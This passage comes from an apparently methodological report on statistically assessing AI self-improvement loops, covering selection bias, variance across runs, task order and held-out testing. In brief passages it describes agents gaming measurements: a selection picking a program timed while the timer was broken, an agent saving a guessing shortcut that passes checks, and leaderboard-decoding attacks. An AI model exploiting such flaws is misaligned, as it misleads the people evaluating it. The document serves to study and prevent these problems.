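The bell curve is also inaccurate for scores near the ends of the scale. For 80 agents that each truly solve 98% of tasks, the formula gives an impossible expected best score of 102.8% on a 50-task test. For agents that solve 2%, it gives 6.8%, while an exact calculation gives about 8%. An assessor can avoid both errors by simulating the test, drawing 80 random scores based on the agents' true success rate, recording the highest, and repeating this a few thousand times.

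Selection can do worse when a score occasionally has huge errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which analyzes hard selection on an imperfect measure, finds that if the errors have much heavier tails than a bell curve, choosing from more and more candidates eventually yields almost no true value, because the winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error. A pass rate can't have this problem, since one task can change it only slightly. But a loop that looks for the fastest program could pick one that ran while the timer was broken, and testing more candidates would make that more likely.

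### Counting selection as optimization

Picking the best of N is a simple form of optimization, and there are two common ways to measure how much optimization a team has done. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) takes the probability of getting an outcome at least as good at random and expresses it in bits, where each bit halves the probability. The best of N falls in roughly the top 1/N of outcomes, so picking it supplies about log₂ N bits. That is 1 bit for the better of two, 6.3 bits for the best of 80 and 7.6 bits for the best of 200.

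The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far selection moves the distribution of results from that of a single draw. Let u be a candidate's position in the ranking of all possible candidates, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of N has a probability density of N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen candidates. This is ln N + (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is

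ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 80, the divergence is 3.39 in natural-logarithm units, or 4.9 bits. This is lower than log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, because the best of 80 candidates falls outside the top 1/80 of possible candidates about 37% of the time. If the team instead kept drawing until a candidate landed in the top 1/80, the divergence would be exactly log₂ 80 bits.

Earlier papers often treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As the number of draws N grows, the better answer becomes nearly certain to appear and the formula's value keeps rising, but the actual divergence never exceeds 1 bit. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to contain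 repeats, which is more plausible for long programs than for yes-or-no answers.

Neither number measures how much the agent improved. Choosing the best of 80 supplies 6.3 bits whether the agents are identical or differ with t = 3. The real gain is zero if they are identical, but with t = 3 it is about 3 points on 50 tasks and could reach 7 with perfect measurement. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses the divergence to measure how much optimization someone has done and the expected value of the true objective to measure how well it worked.

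A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay raises a different objection, that the measure doesn't account for how many trials were needed. A team that writes an excellent agent on its first attempt and a team that finds an equally good one among thousands of random drafts have reached equally improbable outcomes, but only the first team has shown it can do this without a large search. That difference is what matters when judging a self-improvement loop, so the bits are useful for describing the researchers' selection but can't replace the number of attempts.

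### Corrections for multiple comparisons

Some papers report a significance test instead of an expected gain. If each test has a probability a of a false success, and none of m independent attempts has any real effect, the probability of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − a)^m.

At the usual a = 5%, this is 23% for five attempts, 64% for 20 and 98% for 80.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides a by m. It keeps the probability of any false success below a, even if the tests are related. With 80 agents, each agent would be tested at 0.05/80 = 0.000625. If the original agent's success rate is exactly 30%, an agent tested on 50 tasks needs 27 successes to pass, instead of 21 without the correction. The correction also makes the team miss more real improvements. An agent that truly solves 40% of tasks would pass the uncorrected test 44% of the time and the corrected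 one 3% of the time. Bonferroni is therefore best for a small number of attempts, or when the team makes one headline claim and a mistake would be serious.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is better when a team wants a list of the changes that help. Suppose it has tried 80 changes to an agent's code. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q/80, and accepts the first k changes, where q is the share of false discoveries the team will tolerate. With q = 10% and 20 accepted changes, it should expect no more than about two to be useless. Krishnamachari recommends the procedure as the default for reporting which of many tests are significant. The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, so the team can't claim the same 10% for the most impressive change. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or related in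 certain ways.

When tests are closely related, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because 80 variations on one agent don't provide 80 independent chances of a false positive. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, propose a method that accounts for this. It repeatedly shuffles the data to remove any real effect, runs all m tests on each shuffled dataset and records the smallest p-value. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the smallest from the real data.

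Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study that tested many foods and linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes and repeated the tests, a p-value this small turned up about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value is 0.28, which is no evidence of a link. Mandl and colleagues apply the method to different analyses of one dataset, about oxygen levels during brain surgery, where a few ordinary choices produced 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 analyses.

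A team that tested 80 new agents and the original on the same tasks could do something similar. It would shuffle the 81 results among the agents within each task, then calculate the largest lead any agent has over the one now labeled as the original. This keeps the effect of easy and hard tasks, so the team doesn't have to guess ρ. But it tests only whether all 81 agents are interchangeable. If some are plainly broken, the agents aren't interchangeable, and the shuffle provides little evidence about whether the winner beats the original.

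All these corrections need m, the number of attempts, and the minP method also needs the results of every attempt. If a team made 100 runs but an assessor corrects only for the ten in the paper, the assessor will underestimate how much gain selection alone can produce. Forking paths, where analysis choices depend on the data, can also add opportunities for selection that no log records.

If m is unknown, the assessor can estimate how many attempts would make the result unremarkable, then judge whether the team is likely to have made that many. For example, the bug-repair team scored 63 out of 100. If the original's true rate is exactly 50%, the p-value is 0.006, so the result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to eight attempts. A score of 63 is also 2.6 standard errors above 50, which is the expected best score among about 130 independent candidates with that same true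 rate.

### HELIX and a lead of two tasks

*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) searches for better harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Fan and Huang started with an existing harness called Pi and built 64 alternatives by combining parts from four harnesses. They tested Pi and every alternative once, with the same model and the same 100 programming tasks.

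Pi solved 50 tasks. Of the 64 alternatives, the best solved 52, the next best solved 51, and none of the others beat Pi. Fan and Huang report the best result as a relative improvement of 4.0% and call it positive but narrow. This is a good case for trying out the formulas because they also report what happened to the other alternatives, so an assessor knows how many the best was chosen from.

The formula for equally good candidates does not fit here because the 64 alternatives varied widely in quality. Of these, 23 solved no tasks, and the average across all 64 was only 15. If every alternative had a true success rate of 50%, the best should have scored about 50 + 2.34 × 5 = 61.7. The observed best was almost ten points lower, but this does not show that the search did worse than luck.

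The formula for differing candidates doesn't help much either, because the claim that matters is about the winner's lead over Pi, which the formula doesn't cover. The 23 zeros and the average of 23.5 among the rest imply that the 64 scores had a standard deviation of at least 11 points, while measurement error contributes at most 5. By the formula, then, at least four-fifths of the winner's 37-point lead over the average alternative is real. That is probably true, but it only shows that the winner is better than a group containing many broken harnesses.

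That claim depends on how many alternatives were about as good as Pi. If there were two, luck alone should put the better-scoring one 2.8 points above Pi's true rate, and if there were five, the best-scoring one should be 5.8 points above it. The more the harnesses tended to get lucky or unlucky on the same tasks, the smaller these leads would be. So a few good alternatives, rather than 64 attempts, would be enough to produce a two-point lead.

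Comparing the two harnesses task by task leads to the same conclusion. Only tasks that one solved and the other didn't affect this comparison. The winner's two-task lead could come from two such tasks, both solved by the winner, or from 22, with 12 solved by the winner and 10 by Pi. If each of these tasks were a coin toss, the winner would lead by at least two 25% of the time in the first case and 42% of the time in the second. The lead is therefore not statistically significant for any number of such tasks, even before correcting for the other 63 alternatives. The winner could be slightly better than Pi, just as good, or somewhat worse.

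Fan and Huang later ran Pi ten times on each of the same 100 tasks. It succeeded in 529 of 1,000 attempts, an average of 52.9 tasks per run. This is higher than the winner's single score of 52, so Pi's original 50 was probably a little low by chance, which would explain at least part of the reported lead. The follow-up did not include the winner, so there is no corresponding average for it.

The follow-up also included two other alternatives, which Fan and Huang had picked to study how they worked. Neither had beaten Pi in the first test, but they now succeeded in 549 and 546 attempts. If all attempts were independent, a difference of 20 successes would have a standard error of about 22. This is only a rough guide because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, but it gives little reason to prefer these two alternatives to Pi or to trust the ranking from the first test.

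A test on 55 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, also did not distinguish the winner from Pi. Each harness had two attempts per task and succeeded in 81 of its 110 attempts. These tasks were of a different kind from the original ones, so the result doesn't rule out a small advantage on the original tasks.

Fan and Huang also report that at least one of the 65 harnesses solved 79 of the 100 original tasks, 58% more than Pi solved alone. They say this is not the score of a usable agent, since someone would have to know in advance which harness to use for each task. It is again a best of many, this time chosen separately for each task. Much of the increase may come simply from having 65 attempts, because Pi alone solved 72 of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

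## Repeating the whole loop to measure luck

The selection formulas estimate how much of a score is luck. But luck can also affect a self-improvement loop before anyone scores its result. For instance, the agent might happen to write a very good instruction in round two that every later round builds on. No formula gives the size of that effect, so a team has to measure it by running the whole loop again from the original agent and seeing how far apart the results are.

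### What re-scoring a finished agent leaves out

Chance affects the loop at several points. A language model generates text partly at random, so an agent can repair a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. The environment also varies. For example, a web page may load slowly. If the loop trains a model, the training seed affects what the model learns, and the order of the tasks can matter too. All of these differences affect later rounds, because each round starts from whatever the earlier rounds kept.

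Scoring a finished agent again repeats only the model's word choices and the behavior of the environment. Suppose the final agents from different runs differ in true ability with a standard deviation of σ_L, and repeated scores of one agent differ with a standard deviation of σ_S. If a team runs the loop J times and scores each final agent K times, the variance of the overall average is

σ_L²/J + σ_S²/(JK).

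With σ_L = 3 points and σ_S = 2, scoring one agent ten times leaves an uncertainty of √(9 + 0.4), or 3.1 points, about what the loop usually achieves. Running the loop ten times and scoring each resulting agent once reduces the uncertainty to 1.1 points. A team that scored one agent ten times and used only the spread of those scores would estimate its uncertainty at 0.6 points, about a fifth of the actual 3.1.

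Even σ_S can be large enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested agents that learned nothing between tasks. They combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A two-point gain measured from one run of each agent could easily be noise.

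Setting the temperature to zero should make a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), but the scores still varied between runs because rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In one pair of these runs, a Qwen model produced the same first 93 tokens before the wording of its reasoning differed slightly. One run then searched a single file, put the fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

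Repeating runs on the same tasks also can't measure how much the score depends on which tasks are in the test, which requires new tasks. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. The standard error formula gives 2.2 points for 500 tasks at that success rate because it also includes the variation from drawing an easier or harder set of tasks.

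### How a loop compounds early luck

An unlucky word affects only the current task if the agent starts each task afresh, but it can affect the rest of the run if the agent keeps notes.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, examined two methods in which an agent improves by writing notes while its model stays the same. With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent summarizes the steps of tasks it has solved. With ReasoningBank, it draws lessons from successes and failures, and looks up the most relevant ones before each new task. They ran each method, and an agent with no memory, three times on three web-browsing benchmarks. Most experiments used GPT-5-mini.

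In one set of tasks, the agent had to find distances and travel times on a map website that sometimes failed to load. When it failed, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on the globe, and guessed the driving time from that. The guess was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method in its notes as a lesson. Whether and when this happened depended on chance, and the earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it used the method later.

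The three benchmarks have 12 groups of tasks, so the two methods give 24 comparisons. In 17, scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On 180 tasks about the programming site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run grew from 4.4 points without memory to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap was 10.4 points, but that is only five tasks in a group of 48.

The evidence that memory usually increases the variation is weaker. A standard deviation based on three runs is very rough. If memory had no effect and the scores followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would still rise by more than half in about 31% of comparisons, or about seven of the 24. Ye and colleagues found 11. The direction of the changes is better evidence, since the variation rose in 17 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. But with two other models, ReasoningBank increased the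 variation less often, in seven of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The variation between runs was large for all three models, whether or not memory was adding to it.

The average gains were small by comparison. On the 812 tasks of the WebArena benchmark, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming the two groups vary equally, gave p = 0.23 for this 1.5-point gain. With six runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07. Agent Workflow Memory lowered the score by 0.7 points.

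The original ReasoningBank paper reported a much larger gain, from 46.7% to 53.9%, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 684 of the tasks. Ye and colleagues ran the same model on all 812 and measured 49.0% without memory and 51.0% with it. This isn't an exact replication, because the surrounding software also differed and they told the memory system whether each task had really succeeded, which should have helped it.

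### Task order is one more choice

WebArena numbers its tasks, and researchers usually run them in that order. The early tasks happen to be easier. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks in some groups and fewer than 40% of those after task 150. An agent that keeps notes therefore learns from easy tasks before it meets hard ones, which an agent in real use can't count on.

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with two random task orders, running each method three times per order. An agent without memory treats every task separately, so its score is a baseline for all three orders.

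| Average score | No memory | Numbered order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of 4.5 points in the random orders. With the other two models, it scored below the agent without memory in the first random order, by 3.6 points with one and about one point with the other. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images, ReasoningBank did slightly better in the random orders, so shuffling does not always lower its score.

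The cause is only partly clear. Many of the saved lessons recommended things the agent couldn't do, such as using a website's programming interface when it had only a browser. Better instructions and feedback for the memory system raised ReasoningBank's score in the first random order from 49.8% to 52.7%, but this was still below the score without memory.

An assessor should count task order among the choices that could have produced a result. If a team tried several orders and reported the best, each order counts as an attempt. If it tried only the default order, repeating the run in that order won't show whether the result depends on it, so the safest design is to give every repeat its own random order. A team may also make putting easy tasks first part of its method, but then its claim covers only users who can arrange their tasks that way.

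### Small tests and reported gains in reasoning models

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, have known about these problems for years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) described how hard it was to reproduce even baseline results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that researchers were doing fewer runs because benchmarks had come to need more compute.

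The same thing happened when researchers began to train language models to reason about mathematics. Many of them used AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, on which one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), running each of the smallest tests ten times. One model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points depending on which of five computing clusters ran it.

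The Open-RS models all started from the same small DeepSeek model, and their developers had reported gains of 10–15% on tests that included AIME and AMC. DeepScaleR had the same starting point. These are the remeasured scores, with standard deviations over the ten repeats:

| Model | AIME'24 (30 problems) | AIME'25 (30 problems) | AMC'23 (40 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
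| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models. The largest of the models' nine differences from the starting model was 3.5 points on AMC'23. That is about two standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest of nine differences. DeepScaleR still showed a gain, with leads of 8.3, 8.0 and 4.7 points that are between about 2.5 and 3.8 standard errors.

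These repeats re-score finished models, so they don't show how often the same training would produce an equally good one. Several later papers repeat the training too, usually with three seeds, and some of their gains are clearly larger than the variation between runs.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compares a new training method with an existing one, using the same three seeds for both. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a 95% confidence interval of 1.64 to 4.65. The interval is calculated from the three differences. This technique, called pairing, helps when a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other. But here the seed that gave the old method its best score gave the new one its worst, and treating the six runs as unrelated would have produced a narrower interval.

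*MLToolBench* (2026) is closer to a self-improvement loop because its agent adds to a bank of earlier solutions as it trains. Each of the three runs built only on its own history, and the researchers tested every final checkpoint without choosing among them by test score. Every run beat every run of the comparison method, by an average of 20.8 points on familiar kinds of tasks and 5.0 points on unfamiliar ones.

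*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports that its method beat the best alternative on four mathematics tests, each time by more than either method's standard deviation. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with three runs per method, a lead of one standard deviation is only 1.2 standard errors of the difference. The result is persuasive mainly because it recurs on all four tests.

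Test size still matters when researchers repeat the training. *SD-Search* (2026) used five seeds, and its scores had standard deviations of 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test of 125 questions, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 on tests of more than 3,000.

### Implementing the same idea again

Sometimes a loop produces an idea meant for other people to use, such as a new way to filter data. They will probably write their own code for it, which may work better or worse than the original.

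Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured this by having AI coding agents independently write many programs from the same description of an idea. They collected 3,048 attempts on 31 tasks of sorting table rows into categories. The accuracy of programs written from the same description had a standard deviation of about one point. For 69% to 83% of the programs, all three training seeds gave identical scores, so a team that varied only the seed would have concluded that the results were very stable.

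In the main experiment, the researchers had four ideas per task and five programs per idea. They chose the idea whose programs had the best average score and kept its best program. They then compared that program with 12 new programs for the same idea on separate data. They did this with two kinds of coding agent, one limited to a few steps and one with more freedom.

| Average gain over the baseline, in accuracy points | Limited agent | Freer agent |
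|---|---|---|
| Selected program | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.38 | 0.45 |

More than half of the selected program's gain was therefore specific to that program. The researchers used separate data for the comparison, so scores inflated by selection don't explain the difference. The score used to select the program was even further from what a new program would achieve, by 0.61 points for the limited agent and 1.12 for the freer one.

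These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On the median task, the difference was only about 0.03 points. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that a language model judged faithful to the description, removing one task cut the freer agent's difference from 0.33 points to 0.01. They also found no clear evidence in their main tests that averaging over more programs leads to choosing better ideas. So reimplementation may change little on most tasks and a lot on a few, and it is hard to predict which tasks those will be.

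To estimate how good an idea is, the study also found it best to test each program with one seed and use the remaining time for new programs. This held even though writing and checking a new program took 2.6 or 3.7 times as long as testing another seed, depending on the agent. A second seed would be worth testing only if a new program took at least roughly ten times as long as a seed.

### A gain much larger than the noise

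Some gains are so large that a few repeats are enough to distinguish them from luck. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, to help it answer questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. The builder could test its harness on 195 sample questions and revise it any number of times. They then scored the finished harness on a test of 3,900 questions and repeated each combination of builder and software platform three times.

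GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a harness and averaged 0.763 over 57 runs with one, beating 0.488 in every run. The gain of 0.275 was more than seven times the average standard deviation between repeats of the same combination (0.036), so luck in building or scoring can't plausibly explain it.

The paper's abstract reports a rise from 0.49 to 0.91, but 0.91 is the best of the 57 runs. GPT-5.5, the model that built that harness, averaged 0.875 over its six runs, which is what someone using it to build a harness should expect. The weakest builder, Grok-0.1, averaged 0.563 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The 95% interval for its average change runs from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 0.16, so three runs are too few to tell whether its harnesses help.

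The best and worst repeats of one combination differed by 0.201. Qian and colleagues traced the largest gaps to harnesses that answer some questions with fixed rules in code. A single logic error in those rules can change hundreds of answers. Harnesses that relied only on better prompts were usually more consistent but gained less.

### How many runs to do

The number of runs depends on the smallest gain worth detecting, Δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two methods at the usual 5% significance level, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs of each method as

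n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²,

or about 16 × (σ/Δ)². With σ = 1.5 points, the median in their data, a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent and a one-point difference takes 36. Halving the gain quadruples the work.

Those figures are for agents that don't learn. If a loop's final scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a two-point difference from another loop takes 36 runs of each, and detecting a five-point difference takes six. The formula assumes the standard deviation σ is known, so a team should add a run or two when the formula gives a small number. A team comparing its loop with the original agent needs only about half as many runs of the loop, because the original agent involves no loop and can be scored many times with little compute.

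A few pilot runs give only a rough estimate of σ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4.4 points across three training runs that differed only in their seed. Their scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested. It estimates that confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

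For three to ten runs, the best default is usually an interval based on Student's t-distribution. The interval is the average plus or minus t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n scores (dividing by n − 1). Patterson, Neumann and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. The method assumes the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues checked this for their 12 combinations and found a significant departure in only one, although ten runs can reveal only large departures.

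Patterson and colleagues generally prefer the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed scores. It makes fewer assumptions but needs more data. With three runs, a 95% bootstrap interval for the average stretches from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are symmetric around their true average, the interval misses that average 25% of the time, because that is how often all three runs fall on the same side of it.

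A confidence interval for the average narrows as the number of runs grows, but estimating where one new run is likely to fall requires a prediction interval, whose half-width is t × s × √(1 + 1/n). The table gives both half-widths in units of s, along with the chance that a failure affecting one run in 20 never appears in n runs.

| Runs | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for one new run | True standard deviation, as a multiple of s | Chance of missing a 1-in-20 failure |
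|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 | ± 5.0 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 86% |
| 5 | ± 1.2 | ± 3.0 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 77% |
| 10 | ± 0.7 | ± 2.4 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 60% |

For the five runs in the first bug-repair example, the average gain is 0.8 tasks and s is 3.1, so the interval for the average gain is −3.1 to 4.7. A new run could score from about 41 to 60. Both intervals treat the original's score of 50 as exact and apply only to the same 100 tasks.

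The last column of the table is based on a problem that Patterson and colleagues describe. A well-known learning algorithm failed badly in about 5% of its runs on one simple task, so a researcher who did ten runs had a 60% chance of seeing no failures and overestimating the average. They conclude that five runs are almost never enough to support strong claims, and that the popular choice of 30 runs has no clear justification.

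Teams should therefore publish the score of every run, including those that crashed. Ten numbers fit on one line, and they show whether the average describes a typical run or a mixture of successes and failures. Agarwal and colleagues proposed averaging only the middle half of the scores, which is less sensitive to unusual runs. Patterson and colleagues object that this can hide the failures a user would want to know about. The gap between best and worst is a poor substitute for the full list because it tends to grow with the number of runs. By the best-of-N formula, it should average 1.7 standard deviations for three runs and 2.5 for six.

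### When one run takes weeks

Repeating a whole run is often cheaper than people assume. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a run through all 812 WebArena tasks. But a loop that trains a large model for weeks may be too expensive to run ten times. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, was run three times, and even that many repeats leave an interval so wide that only a large gain can be distinguished from luck.

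Repeating a smaller version of the loop, with a smaller model or fewer rounds, takes less compute and can be used to estimate σ. The estimate may differ somewhat from the full loop's σ. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, final scores had standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters, and 0.5 or less for models with 32 billion.

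A team can also restart the loop several times from a checkpoint halfway through. This measures luck in the later rounds but not in the earlier ones, so it probably understates the variation between full runs. The runs in *MLToolBench* have a similar limitation, because they all started from the same partly trained model. Repeating only the first few rounds captures the early luck, but it doesn't show whether the runs would later diverge further or converge.

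A second full run helps even though a 95% confidence interval from two runs is almost useless, with a t multiplier of 12.7. If the second run ends far below the first, readers know not to expect the first result. A team that can do only one run should claim only what that run achieved.

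## Retesting the chosen settings, checkpoints and agent versions on unused tasks

Repeating a loop shows how much its results vary, but every result may still be too high. If the score reported for each run is that of the agent that did best on the same 100 tasks, ten runs can agree closely even though each chosen agent would do worse on other tasks. To check for this, a team has to score the chosen agent on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

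### Why the winning score is a poor measurement

In round one of the bug-repair loop, the winning page solved 56 of the 100 selection tasks. Suppose its new line tells the agent to look first for program loops that run one step too many, and these 100 tasks happen to contain more bugs of that kind than usual. Rescoring the page on the same tasks will give about 56 again, because the tasks still suit it, but on other tasks it might solve 52%.

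Even if nobody cheats, the problem grows when the loop uses the same selection set in every round. Each round starts from the previous winner, which already suits those tasks, and picks a page that suits them even better. After 30 rounds, the page may contain a dozen lines that were each selected partly because of peculiarities of the 100 tasks. If the agent also reads its failures on those tasks, it can write advice that fits them and little else, such as a warning about one function in one program.

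### Splitting the tasks

A team can prevent most of this by dividing its tasks into three sets before the first run. With 1,000 bug-repair tasks, it might do the following:

1. The agent attempts 200 feedback tasks and reads its failures on them. Nobody uses these scores to choose anything.
2. The program scores each new page on 300 selection tasks and applies the loop's rule. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted the page.
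3. Once the team has settled on one agent, it scores that agent and the original on 500 held-out tasks, once, and reports both scores whatever they are.

A team that also wants to choose among 20 runs with ten checkpoints each needs another selection set, perhaps 200 of the 500 held-out tasks. The loop's selection scores are unreliable for this choice because they favour the runs that fitted its 300 tasks most closely.

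The team should also keep related tasks on the same side of the split, since two bugs from the same project may have nearly the same fix. Even a careful split can leave some overlap. Hu and Tang split their tasks by ID number and later found 12 questions that appeared word for word on both sides. At most two of the 600 held-out tasks were affected in any run, and removing all 12 questions did not change the conclusions.

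A team with few tasks can use nested selection. Suppose it has only 300. It divides them into five groups of 60, sets one group aside, and runs its whole procedure on the other 240, including every choice of setting, seed and checkpoint. Then it scores the winner on the 60. It repeats this from scratch with each of the other groups set aside in turn, and averages the five scores.

The team uses every task in a final test, but never to test an agent it chose using that task. The five winners will differ, so the average estimates how well the procedure works, not how good any one agent is. The method would also require 100 runs instead of 20. Choosing the settings once on all 300 tasks and nesting only the remaining choices would defeat the purpose, because the team would then have used each group of 60 to choose the settings.

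### How quickly reuse wears out a test

A held-out set also loses its value if the team keeps testing on it. How fast this happens depends on whether the team uses the earlier scores in each new attempt.

A program with no knowledge of a subject can score well above chance on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions if it receives its total score after each attempt. Suppose it submits 100 sets of random answers. By the best-of-N formula, the best set should score about 63, but the program can do much better by combining the sets. It first reverses all the answers in every set that scored below 50, so that each set is at least half right. A random score differs from 50 by four on average, so each set then has about a 54% chance of answering a given question correctly. A majority vote of the 100 sets is right on about 79 of the 100 questions. On new questions, the program would still score 50%.

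Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards in *The Ladder*. For *k* attempts on *n* tasks, the amount by which luck is expected to inflate the best score grows roughly like √(ln *k*/*n*) if the attempts are fixed in advance. If each attempt can depend on earlier scores, it can grow like √(*k*/*n*), which is much larger when *k* is large.

Limiting how much each score reveals can slow this down. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard shows a new best score only if it beats the old one by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The method in *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. It reveals information from the held-out data only when the two differ noticeably, and adds random noise to that information.

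In practice, reusing a test set seems to inflate scores much less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle. Competitors could check their entries against a public test set repeatedly, but a private test set, used once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the public and private scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

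The two findings are compatible because Kaggle competitors try to build good models rather than decode the test, and public test sets often contain thousands of examples. On 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of 1,000 random sets of answers should score only 51.6%, although the voting attack could still reach 60%. Many self-improvement loops choose among hundreds of candidates with 100 tasks or fewer, and some show the agent its failures on those same tasks. The Kaggle results are therefore weak evidence that these loops would score as high on new tasks.

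### Language models rewriting their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the effect of reusing a selection set in a real loop. In each round, a small Qwen language model reads its current instruction and four tasks it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The program scores them on the selection set, which stays the same for all 20 rounds, and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Another 600 held-out tasks, which the loop never uses, give the true accuracy.

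For the main experiment, they wrote down their hypotheses before the first run and ran each version eight times. The model read wrong answers from a separate pool of 256 tasks, so changing the size of the selection set affected only the selection. The model had to sort questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sort bank customers' messages by purpose (Banking77), or solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In this table, the gain is the rise in held-out accuracy from the original instruction to the final one, and the excess is the final selection score minus the held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

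| Model size and tasks | Gain, 16 selection tasks | Excess, 16 selection tasks | Gain, 256 selection tasks | Excess, 256 selection tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

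The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, selection scores in the 16-task loops rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. The larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but on GSM8K it made no clear difference to the gain, although it required 16 times as many evaluations.

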